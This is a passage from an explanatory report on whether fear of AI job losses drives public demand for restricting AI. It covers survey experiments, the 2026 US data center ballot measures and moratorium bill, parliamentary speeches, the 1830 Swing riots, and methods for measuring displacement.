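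Everyone then answered the question "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" and wrote two arguments for their answer. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, relative to the comparison group.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
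| Makes a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action, but 64% of the comparison group already wanted politicians to intervene, so most of the demand existed before anyone read the statement. The effect was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Battiston and colleagues described their findings as similar across the three countries, but the gap between Italy and Germany is larger than chance would usually produce.

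The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that AI takes jobs, because the statement combined a forecast with a promise. Some readers may have wanted politicians to intervene because a politician had just offered a reasonable-sounding plan. Readers also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so its arguments were fresh in their minds when they wrote their own.

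"Intervene" is also vague, so someone who wants subsidies for AI companies could answer yes. The balanced statement made people more likely both to want intervention and to make pro-market arguments, which suggests that some of the added demand was for help with adopting AI.

When people chose from a list of nine policies, the pessimistic statement had less effect than its 6.7 points would suggest. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so pessimism about jobs can't explain the rise. Reading anything about the subject may have made people more willing to support several policies. But support for taxing companies that use robots was clearly higher among people who read the pessimistic statement than among those who read the optimistic one.

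In their written arguments, about 30% of the whole sample mentioned job losses, while about 39% gave some other reason to be wary of AI, such as security risks, harm to humanity or distrust of AI companies. A person could be counted in both groups. Many people would probably still want the government to act even if they no longer worried about jobs.

### Watching ChatGPT do one's own work

In another experiment, workers saw what AI could do and drew their own conclusions. *What if you see it?* (Gallego, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 6,000 people in Germany, Italy and the United States who worked in 98 occupations exposed to generative AI. Some respondents watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. A translator, for instance, might have watched it translate a document.

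On average, the video made workers more optimistic about AI, but a substantial share felt more threatened. Gallego (2026), a later summary of the study in *What if you see it?*, reports that workers who felt more threatened became more supportive of AI regulation, automation taxes, trade protection, and giving workers a say in how companies are run. Workers who became more optimistic became less supportive of these policies.

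This experiment is the most direct evidence that feeling threatened by AI makes people want it restricted, but it depends on a difficult comparison. The researchers could randomly choose who watched the video, but not who felt threatened by it. Viewers who felt threatened may already have been more suspicious of technology, so comparing them with everyone who didn't watch would be misleading. They should be compared with non-viewers who would have felt threatened if they had watched.

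Nobody can identify those people directly, because the same person can't both watch and not watch the video. The researchers used principal stratification, which sorts people into groups by how the video would change their feelings and estimates the effect within each group. This method must rely on assumptions about who belongs to which group. The video may also have changed policy views for reasons other than fear for jobs. For example, a translator who spotted a mistake in ChatGPT's work might want regulation because she thinks the software is unreliable.

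The two summaries differ on compensation. In December 2025, Gallego and colleagues reported that threatened workers became more supportive of both redistribution and regulation. By April 2026, Gallego was reporting that the effects were mainly on support for new policies aimed at AI, rather than for traditional welfare programs. The finding on restriction appears in both summaries, so it is firmer than the finding on compensation.

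### Limiting the technology or helping the worker

Many political scientists expected that people who fear losing their jobs to technology would want insurance against it. A claims processor who thinks software may replace her, for example, has a reason to want better unemployment pay. In their review of earlier research, Haslberger and colleagues found that most studies showed a link between the risk of losing work to technology and support for unemployment benefits or redistribution. Only a handful found a link between that risk and support for retraining.

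Those studies mostly compared people whose risk already differed. When researchers randomly assigned people to read about the risk, the link to support for social policy was weaker. In one such experiment, published by Gallego and others in 2022, information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. The workers who felt threatened by the ChatGPT video responded similarly.

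One possible reason why new fears lead people to favor restrictions over compensation is that many people have only recently started to think about rules for AI. A video or a news story may therefore change their views on those rules more easily than their views on welfare, which are often tied to a lifetime of party loyalty. Another possible reason is that compensation helps only after the loss. If Ruth wants to keep processing claims, a monthly payment is a poor substitute, and retraining may look pointless if she expects AI to take over the next job too.

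But seeing what AI can do doesn't always make people want it restricted. The Britons whom Haslberger and colleagues encouraged to use ChatGPT became less supportive of limits on AI, as did the workers in the video study who became more optimistic. Seeing AI at work seems to increase support for limits only among people who find it threatening.

The two studies' results differ on compensation. The British ChatGPT users became more supportive of progressive social policy, while the more optimistic video viewers moved away from redistribution, at least in the first summary. The video viewers all worked in occupations exposed to AI and may have been thinking more about their own careers.

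Some policies are hard to classify. A tax on automation restricts the technology by making it more expensive to replace workers, but the government could spend the revenue on unemployment pay, and someone who supports the tax may care only about that revenue. Battiston and colleagues' survey also let people support as many policies as they liked without trade-offs, so it doesn't show which ones they would give up if they had to choose.

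People can also respond to a threat to jobs without demanding restrictions or compensation. In the experiment that AlphaGalileo described, some people lost trust in democratic institutions after reading that AI would replace workers. They may not have expected the government to restrict AI competently or pay compensation fairly.

### When new information doesn't change policy views

Several experiments found little or no effect on what people wanted from government. UC Merced reports that the forecasts Menon and Zhang showed to 2,440 US adults didn't meaningfully change support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. But the forecasts barely changed how many job losses people expected, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of changing that belief. Both policies are also forms of compensation, so support for them doesn't show whether people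 wanted AI slowed down.

Zhang's earlier research is better evidence against a simple link between believing that AI takes jobs and wanting it restricted. In studies published in 2022, she gave people information about the risk of automation, either in general or for particular jobs. Haslberger and colleagues report that the information changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences.

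Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested whether reassuring people, rather than warning them, would reduce their demand for government help. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany, all working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to reduce unemployment.

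One randomly chosen group read that new technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because it can make companies more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a study of industrial robots in 17 advanced economies, which found that hours worked had stayed the same. Another group read that the same study had found a shift from less qualified to more qualified workers, and a comparison group read neither text.

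The reassuring text reduced concern about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. This is a small change, enough to move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 44th percentile if answers followed a bell curve. The text about different kinds of workers had little effect, probably because almost everyone already believed that automation would hurt some groups more than others.

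Before reading anything, people had said whether they expected technological progress to raise or lower the value of human work. Arntz and colleagues used these answers to divide them into optimists, pessimists and neutrals, and the reassuring text affected the three groups differently:

- **Optimists** wanted less government intervention than before.
- **Neutrals** wanted somewhat more, though the change was smaller.
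- **Pessimists** didn't change their policy views, although they accounted for most of the fall in concern about national unemployment.

The result for pessimists is the most surprising. If they wanted the government to act mainly because they were concerned about national unemployment, they should have wanted less action once that concern fell. They may still have had other concerns. Nearly 90% of respondents thought automation would affect social groups unequally, and a pessimist could come to believe that the total number of jobs will not fall while still expecting clerks and factory workers to suffer.

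People's different fears about automation were only loosely related. Concern about national unemployment correlated with concern about inequality at 0.3, and neither correlated above 0.1 with fear for one's own job. Information that reduces one fear may therefore not reduce the others.

Without the experiment, the link between fear of automation and the policies people want would have looked much stronger. In an earlier version of the paper, Arntz and colleagues compared people's existing opinions and found that those more concerned about automation wanted considerably more government support. The difference was about as large as the one between rich and poor households, and it remained after the researchers accounted for political views, income and type of work. But general pessimism could explain both the concern and the desire for support.

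The study has two limits as evidence about AI. Its summary measure of people's policy views used questions on redistribution, poverty, unemployment support and help with finding or keeping work, so it is mainly evidence about compensation. Participants were also given evidence about factory robots, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and a skeptical reader in 2026 could reasonably object that this can't show what chatbots will do to office jobs. Reassuring people about AI today would require newer evidence, and the payroll records for young workers in exposed occupations would make the message less reassuring.

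### Why the results differ

Some experiments may have found no average effect because people's views moved in opposite directions. Suppose 100 workers watch a video of AI doing their job. Thirty feel more threatened, and support for a limit on AI rises by 10 percentage points among them. Fifty feel more optimistic, and support among them falls by six points. The overall change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, although the video changed how most of the workers felt. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the video had no effect on policy views.

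People's responses also depend on what they believed beforehand. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about technology. People already convinced that AI destroys jobs can't become much more convinced. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic.

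These experiments measure what one more message does to people who have already heard many, so a small effect doesn't rule out a large effect of the belief itself. If a worker has wanted AI restricted since she first read about mass layoffs in 2025, another warning in 2026 won't change her answer, but her belief about jobs may still be the reason for it. This explanation works less well for the pessimists whom Arntz and colleagues reassured, because their concern did fall.

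The experiments also took place at very different times. In 2019, most people had never used software that could write a report. Battiston and colleagues ran their survey in late 2024, when the leading parties in all three countries rarely mentioned AI, so they wrote that the issue was not prominent in people's minds. By October 2026, data centers were an important subject in major US election campaigns. Voters who have heard both parties talk about AI may have firmer opinions than the people in these experiments did, or may have started to take their party's side.

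The effect of a message can also fade. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in what they wanted from government. With about 750 people per group, the test could have missed a small remaining effect, and the US election and the collapse of the German government had given people other things to think about. In a follow-up to the 2019 experiment, by contrast, people who had read the reassuring evidence had not returned to their earlier beliefs. Battiston and colleagues cited research suggesting that facts affect people for longer than messages that only bring a subject to mind.

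Haslberger and colleagues raised the broader concern that giving people information in a survey often fails to change what they do, even when real experience with technology does. If so, reading a paragraph about automation may be a poor substitute for spending a year in an office where the software improves and colleagues who leave aren't replaced.

### From an answer to a signature

People can support a policy in a survey without acting on it, so Battiston and colleagues also offered everyone a choice of three real petitions on Change.org, which matched the optimistic, balanced and pessimistic statements. The pessimistic one supported protecting workers from automation and AI. The researchers first added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would worry about being identified.

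Almost 43% of the people surveyed said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. Of the signers, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. So only about 1% of the sample, or some 120 people, signed the pessimistic petition, which warned about AI's effect on workers.

The survey's design caused some of this drop. The polling company didn't allow a link to the petitions where people made their choice, so respondents had to wait until the final screen, click through to another website and sign there. Some who had meant to sign may have given up. Battiston and colleagues calculated that 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but this assumes that every American would first answer questions about AI and then be invited to sign.

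The statements affected people's willingness to sign differently from their demand for intervention:

| Said they would sign | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |
| The pessimistic petition | −2.3 | No clear change | No clear change |
| The optimistic petition | No clear change | −3.4 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to act. Most of this drop was among people who had no clear opinion about technology and jobs beforehand. Hearing that AI might create jobs may have left them unsure what to ask for.

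People over 65 were an exception. After they read the pessimistic statement, the share who said they would sign the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points. Few of them can have been trying to protect their own jobs. But when researchers examine many groups, as they did here, one or two will often stand out by chance.

These results describe what people said they would do. The researchers couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether the pessimistic statement produced more signatures. Each person also decided alone, so Nora, the claims processor who would sign a petition only after three colleagues had, probably wouldn't have signed. The same message might produce more action in an office or union branch where many people are already worried.

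Opinions and actions also differed in the 2019 survey. Arntz and colleagues entered everyone in a lottery for a prize of $1,000 (€1,000 in Germany) and asked them to decide in advance how much they would give to charities, such as food banks. People who expected automation to raise unemployment or inequality wanted more government support for others, but they pledged less of their own prize. They may have wanted to keep the money in case they lost their jobs, or thought that helping displaced workers was the government's responsibility.

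Fear of losing jobs to AI may also influence voters less than other economic fears. Battiston and colleagues cited earlier research in which candidates gained less support by promising to protect workers from automation or AI than by promising to protect them from immigration or companies moving jobs abroad. Voters may find it harder to say who is to blame when software replaces workers, or may doubt that a politician can stop it.

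In the follow-up survey, a quarter of people said they had looked up a political leader's position on automation or AI. Half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject. For most of them, this meant discussing it with family, friends and colleagues.

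## How public demand has turned into restrictions

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and opponents of development won at least 95% of them in each of three counts. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count of 40 wins in 41 measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports 39 wins in 41, and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports 46 in 47.

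Public opposition to a technology rarely turns into law easily. People who dislike a technology may still vote on prices or party loyalty, in which case politicians can safely ignore their objections. Opponents also need a decision they can influence. A town in Ohio can vote on whether a company builds a data center nearby, but not on whether an insurer buys claims software. To get a law through a legislature, opponents need politicians who expect to gain by passing it.

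### What the towns voted on

Lundry, who ran a website that tracked the measures, grouped them by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
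| Planning rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on construction | 1 | 87% |

Only 25 of the 47 were bans or pauses, and advisory votes aren't binding. The narrow results for general planning rules suggest that voters wanted to stop data centers and cared much less about procedures for large projects.

The city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

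These towns don't represent the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a company has proposed a project or residents have organized against one, and the 47 contests drew only about 260,000 votes. But opposition was also common elsewhere. Lundry reported that 76% of voters and 62% of Republicans in a CBS News exit poll opposed having a data center in their own community.

### How far fear for jobs explains the votes

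Someone who opposes data centers to protect office jobs has little reason to care where the centers are built. A claims processor in New Jersey can lose her job to software running in Virginia as easily as to software running down the road. But higher water use and the loss of farmland mostly affect people who live nearby.

In a Stockton University poll that Lundry described, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Fear for jobs can't easily explain the 25-point rise in opposition between the national and local questions. It could explain some of the 40% who opposed data centers nationally, though they may have had other reasons.

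Job losses also rank low among the concerns people report about data centers. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot.ai, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, 15% named harms from AI, 15% strain on the electricity grid and 13% water use. "Harms from AI" could include job losses, but also fake videos or loss of control, so at most 15% were mainly worried about jobs. OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably prefer a finding that voters dislike electricity bills to one that they dislike AI. But the result agrees with the Quinnipiac poll, in which electricity costs were the most common reported reason for opposing a local data center.

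Some people who want AI development to continue don't want a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. Only 29% of them would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it.

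Job fears may still have contributed in ways these questions don't measure. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns, along with energy bills and land use. People who would accept a higher energy bill for a technology they expect to help them might not accept it for one they expect to replace them. Someone who resents AI for threatening her job may also find that complaints about water are more effective at a council meeting.

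Researchers could test whether fear for jobs affected the votes by comparing precincts that were equally close to a proposed site, had similar electricity prices and usually voted for the same party. If it did, the precincts with more office workers in occupations exposed to AI should have voted more heavily for restriction. The polls suggest that the effect would be small. The votes are good evidence that Americans will restrict AI's infrastructure, but not that they did so to save jobs.

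### Whether the issue decided who won office

A ballot measure lets people vote against a data center without giving up anything else they want, which an election for Congress doesn't. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area but mostly voted for Republican candidates. A politician could ignore such opposition without losing many votes.

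Estimates of how many votes the issue moved depend on what pollsters ask. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers mattered greatly or decisively when they chose a candidate for Congress, but 90% said this about government corruption and 89% about the cost of living. In the TrueDot survey, only 3% named data centers as the most important issue.

TrueDot also tested the effect of its wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. Asking how much the positions mattered without first asking whether they did seems to have led more people to report an influence.

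Candidates who opposed data centers won important races. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions on data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that the new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a temporary ban until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may soon cost Texas $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said rural voters were angry that officials who were closing schools were "also giving billions to data centers".

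These candidates might have won without the issue, since Trump and his party were unpopular for many reasons. The magazine Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation was that Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, so the ads no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message.

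What politicians think won the election may matter more for legislation than what actually won it. Lundry cited an August memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, later lost his seat. After the vote, the advocacy group Climate Power released an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group wants politicians to act on that figure, which is a reason for caution, but legislators who believe it have a motive to propose restrictions.

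### The bill to stop data center construction nationwide

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt the construction and expansion of AI data centers nationwide. According to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress.

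Fear for jobs is much more prominent in this bill than in the local votes. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begins with ten statements about the dangers of AI, nearly all of them quotations from technology leaders or claims about them. Six are about replacing human workers, including the forecasts by Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman that had already circulated in the news. All six are predictions or company plans rather than counts of jobs that AI has already taken. The other four concern the speed of change, surveillance, the risk of human extinction and the size of a data center in Louisiana.

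The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth that AI companies generate with the public. They would also have to stop new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment, and give affected communities the power to reject the centers.

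The bill uses a ban on construction to obtain a form of compensation. Companies that want to build would have a reason to accept a law that shares their gains. If Congress does nothing now, construction continues, but under the bill, inaction would keep the ban in place.

The sponsors gave different reasons in public. Sanders objected to a few billionaires making decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy, according to the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, she cited government surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentions workers only in its summary of what the bill would require. A broad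 list of reasons can attract people with different worries, but it also makes their support harder to interpret.

### What members of 33 parliaments propose

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how politicians in 33 countries talk about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 parliamentary speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, searched them for terms related to AI and automation, and used a language model to classify the results. The model's classification of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's for 98% of the 538 speeches that both had classified.

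Only 5,317 speeches, or about one in 285, concerned AI and work. But between 2023 and early 2026, speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of the total, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%.

Liberal parties raised the subject slightly more often than others, and green and radical-left parties slightly less often, but the differences were within the margin of error. The parties disagreed about whether AI was good for workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a view described AI as a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. A speech could mention both threats and opportunities, and social democrats mentioned the two about equally often.

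The radical right's position is unexpected because earlier research had linked automation risk with support for such parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggested that these parties find it easier to talk about national competitiveness than about workplace protections.

The table shows which responses politicians proposed.

| Response | Share of all proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Support for adoption | 55.2% | Investment, infrastructure, help for companies |
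| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, worker consultation, bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, AI education |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

The "regulation and restriction" category includes policies that would hardly slow AI down. Its largest group, at 36%, concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Politicians who warn about job losses often propose rules about something else, or no rules at all. Job displacement and lost income accounted for 53% of what politicians said about AI as a threat to work, but safeguards against displacement made up 27% of the category, or about 6% of all proposals.

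The data cover speeches, not laws, and governing parties spoke more favorably of AI than opposition parties did. The US speeches leaned strongly toward opportunity, but the data end six months before the midterm elections. Chueri and Törnberg warned that their results can't prove politicians are ignoring the public, because surveys of voters cover different countries and years. Still, in US local votes on data centers, voters chose restriction far more readily than most of these politicians did.

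### How riots against threshing machines spread

Most farm laborers in England in 1830 could not vote, so they attacked threshing machines instead. Many of them earned their winter living by threshing, which meant beating grain with a hand tool to loosen it from the husks. The machines did the same work with far fewer people. Between the summer of 1830 and early 1831, there were nearly 3,000 incidents of arson, machine breaking and other unrest across the country, which historians call the Swing riots.

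In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines. Parishes with a recorded machine had a 26.1% probability of a riot, compared with 13.6% for other parishes. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread (7.6% compared with 5.5%).

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide some of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate it. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The riots could not have changed the soil, and soil type had no clear relationship with unrest before 1830. Places with lighter soils had more machines and, in 1830, more riots.

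By this method, each additional recorded machine led to 6.4 riots, which can't be true of every machine. The average parish had 0.06 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at that rate the machines would have caused about 0.40 riots per parish, more than occurred. The likely reason is that the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a published advertisement for one. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore stronger than the estimate of how many riots each machine caused.

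Machines were rare in the records, so about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine. Some of these parishes had unrecorded machines. Others may have rioted over low wages or poor relief, or because neighboring parishes had rioted.

Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, tested the influence of neighbors by following 10,335 parishes for 40 weeks. In simplified form, they estimated:

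riots this week = parish effect + week effect + β × (riots within 10 km last week) + γ × (own riots last week) + error

The parish effect accounts for conditions such as poverty that hardly changed in 40 weeks, and the week effect accounts for news that reached everyone at once. β was 0.0029, which means that one more riot nearby added an average of 0.0029 riots to a parish the following week. The average parish had only 0.0054 riots a week, so this was an increase of more than half. It also had 34 parishes nearby, so one riot led to about 34 × 0.0029, or 0.1, more riots around it. At the height of the unrest, each riot led to more than one other on average, so the number of riots grew.

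Parishes close to a recent fair, where people met to trade, had more riots. Living near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper had no detectable effect on how riots spread. Aidt and colleagues concluded that the news traveled through personal and trade contacts. They had no record of who knew whom, so they used distance in place of friendship, whereas the Danish researchers could link people through family, work and school.

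Riots also spread more easily to parishes that had sent more petitions to parliament on subjects such as slavery, which suggests that these parishes had experienced organizers. *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) finds that such organizers helped riots spread but didn't start them. Economic conditions started the riots, and the spread between parishes more than tripled the direct effect of a change in local conditions.

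The Swing riots show that opposition to a machine can spread well beyond the places where it has replaced workers, but the comparison with AI has limits. A threshing machine stood on the same farm as the work it took, so laborers who broke it could hope to get the work back. Residents of Wilmington can reject a data center, but local employers can still use AI that runs elsewhere. Caprettini and Voth also found that machines had only a third as much effect on riots in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, probably because laborers there could find other work. Yet Americans revolted against data centers in 2026 despite low unemployment, which is another sign that the revolt was mostly about something other than lost work.

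### Whether early restriction is excessive

The case against acting now is that restrictions do harm today, while most of the harm they are supposed to prevent is still a forecast. A ban on data centers can deprive a town of construction jobs and tax revenue, and a national ban could delay useful products. People rarely notice such losses. A patient can't campaign for a treatment that researchers would have found sooner with more computing power, just as the graduate Ruth's insurer never hired can't complain about AI. The magazine Reason called the backlash against data centers a "moral panic". If voters have overestimated the harm because the same few stories reached them repeatedly, the restrictions may be a harmful mistake.

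The case for acting early is that AI's effects on work aren't fixed in advance. Chueri and Törnberg pointed out that the same technology can replace workers or assist them, depending on how governments and employers introduce it. Limits may also be easier to set before companies reorganize around the software.

Another argument for acting early is that workers have more bargaining power before AI is in use. Ruth's insurer may first need planning permission for a data center somewhere, a favorable law and the cooperation of its staff. Workers can ask for something in return, such as retraining or a share of the savings. Once the software is in place and Ruth has left, the insurer no longer needs her cooperation, and the government has less reason to make it pay her. The moratorium bill follows this logic and would withhold permission to build until the public has a claim on the gains.

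Displaced workers and their friends can still vote, though. The Danish case can support either side, because the government cut unemployment insurance and then lost the next election to parties that opposed the cut. Early bargaining doesn't guarantee compensation either, since compensation made up only 2.3% of the proposals in the 33 parliaments.

The fact that a harm hasn't happened yet doesn't settle the matter, because people buy fire insurance before a fire. A simplified test is whether:

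probability of the harm × size of the harm × share that the restriction would prevent > cost of the restriction

If there is a 20% chance that AI will cost a region's workers $1 billion, and a one-year pause would prevent half of that loss, the pause would be worth up to $100 million. If it would prevent only 1% of the loss, that falls to $2 million. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a restriction because they expect it to prevent different amounts of harm.

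Local bans on data centers do badly by this test if the aim is to protect jobs, because companies can build elsewhere and sell the same software everywhere. A national moratorium would have more effect, but it would slow helpful uses of AI along with harmful ones and leave existing data centers running. Cameron described a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public skepticism slow the spread of AI enough to keep its effects on jobs "manageable". The scenario does not estimate the effect of any particular law.

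The local bans are easier to defend as protection for the neighbors. If a data center would raise a town's electricity bills or use up its water, a ban there prevents nearly all the local harm, and the people who vote for it also give up the tax revenue.

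## Measuring actual and perceived harm separately

Suppose AI has eliminated 400 jobs in each of two invented counties, Alder and Birch, which have 200,000 workers each. In Alder, an insurer laid off 300 people on the same day, and its chief executive told reporters that software would do their work. In Birch, dozens of employers each left a few vacancies unadvertised. People in Alder now talk about AI constantly, while people in Birch rarely think about it.

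A research institute then publishes an "AI impact index", the average of a score for job losses and a score for worry. Both counties score 20 out of 100 for job losses. Alder scores 80 for worry and Birch scores 20, so the index is 50 in Alder and 20 in Birch. A state that used the index to divide retraining money would give Alder two and a half times as much, although both counties lost the same number of jobs to AI. A county with a score of 80 for job losses and 20 for worry would also get 50, but it would need far more help than Alder. If Alder's index fell to 40 the next year, the index would not show whether job losses or worry had fallen.

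### Six numbers instead of one

It would be more useful to publish six numbers side by side. The figures for the two counties are invented.

| Quantity | Sample question or data source | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, estimated against a comparison group | Payroll records for occupations more and less exposed to AI | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Employer-attributed loss | "In the past year, how many jobs did you cut or leave vacant because AI now does the work?" | 0.15% | 0% |
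| Worker-attributed loss | "In the past year, did you lose a job because AI took over your work?" | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share who know someone affected | "Do you know anyone who lost a job in the past year because AI took over their work?" | 40% | 7% |
| Believed national share | "Out of every 1,000 US jobs, how many do you think AI has taken over in the past year?" | 8% | 1% |
| Expected future share | "Out of every 1,000 US jobs, how many do you think AI will take over in the next five years?" | 25% | 10% |

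The table shows that Alder's employers and workers blame AI more often than Birch's do, and that Alder's residents give a much higher estimate of the damage AI has done nationally. Residents of both counties are estimating the same national figure, so at least one county's average must be wrong. Their forecasts can't be checked for five years, so pollsters should keep the answers and compare them with what happens.

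The questions ask whether AI "took over" the work because "because of AI" would also cover people whose employer laid them off to pay for computing equipment. They ask for a number because "fewer jobs" is vague. But people are poor at estimating small shares. The Danes in Alt and colleagues' survey guessed, on average, that national unemployment was 8.5%, when it was about 6%. A survey about AI should therefore include a question with a known answer, such as how many out of every 1,000 workers are unemployed. If people in Alder also guess far too high on that question, some of their 8% reflects difficulty with numbers rather than a belief about AI.

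The displacement estimate also needs a margin of error. Hartley and colleagues' results were compatible with both no effect and a fairly serious one, so reporting 0.2% alone would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

### Estimating job losses from what people know about their acquaintances

The share of people who know someone affected can't distinguish a common harm in small circles from a rare harm in large ones. Researchers can get further by asking how many affected people each respondent knows, then comparing the total with the number of people the respondents know altogether. This is the network scale-up method:

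share affected = affected people reported ÷ all people known

If 2,000 respondents have 300 acquaintances each, they have 600,000 in total. If they report 600 people who lost a job to AI, the estimate is 600 ÷ 600,000, or 0.1%. Someone whom two respondents know counts twice in both totals, so overlap doesn't distort the estimate. If the pollster had asked respondents only about their own jobs, a rate of 0.1% would have produced about two cases, too few for a useful estimate.

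The method is meant for groups that are hard to find with ordinary surveys. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, list studies of earthquake deaths in Mexico City, heroin use in 14 US cities and choking incidents among Italian children. They explain that the basic version assumes that people form ties at random, know the relevant facts about everyone they know, and report those facts accurately. Earlier research had cast doubt on all three assumptions.

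Feehan and Salganik's correction starts from simple bookkeeping. Every report has a person who makes it and a person it is about, so the number of reports people make equals the number that others receive. If only affected people receive reports, then:

number affected = total reports ÷ average number of people who would report each affected person

Suppose the adults of a town make a total of 12,000 reports of displaced workers, and 60 people report each displaced worker. The town then has 12,000 / 60 = 200 displaced workers. The basic method would instead divide by 300, the number of people an average resident knows, and estimate only 40.

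Their results also show how to correct the basic estimate when researchers can measure or guess three other numbers:

corrected share = basic share × accuracy ÷ (relative network size × awareness)

Accuracy is the share of reports that are true. Relative network size is the number of people displaced workers know, divided by the number other people know. Awareness is the share of a displaced worker's acquaintances who know that AI took the job and would report it. The table applies the formula to the 0.1% estimate.

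| Assumption | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| All reports are true, networks are equal and everyone knows | 0.1% |
| Only a third of acquaintances know that AI took the job | 0.3% |
| Displaced workers know 25% more people than others do | 0.08% |
| Only one report in five is true | 0.02% |
| All three problems at once | 0.05% |

The same 600 reports could therefore mean 0.02% or 0.3%, a fifteenfold difference, even before allowing for chance.

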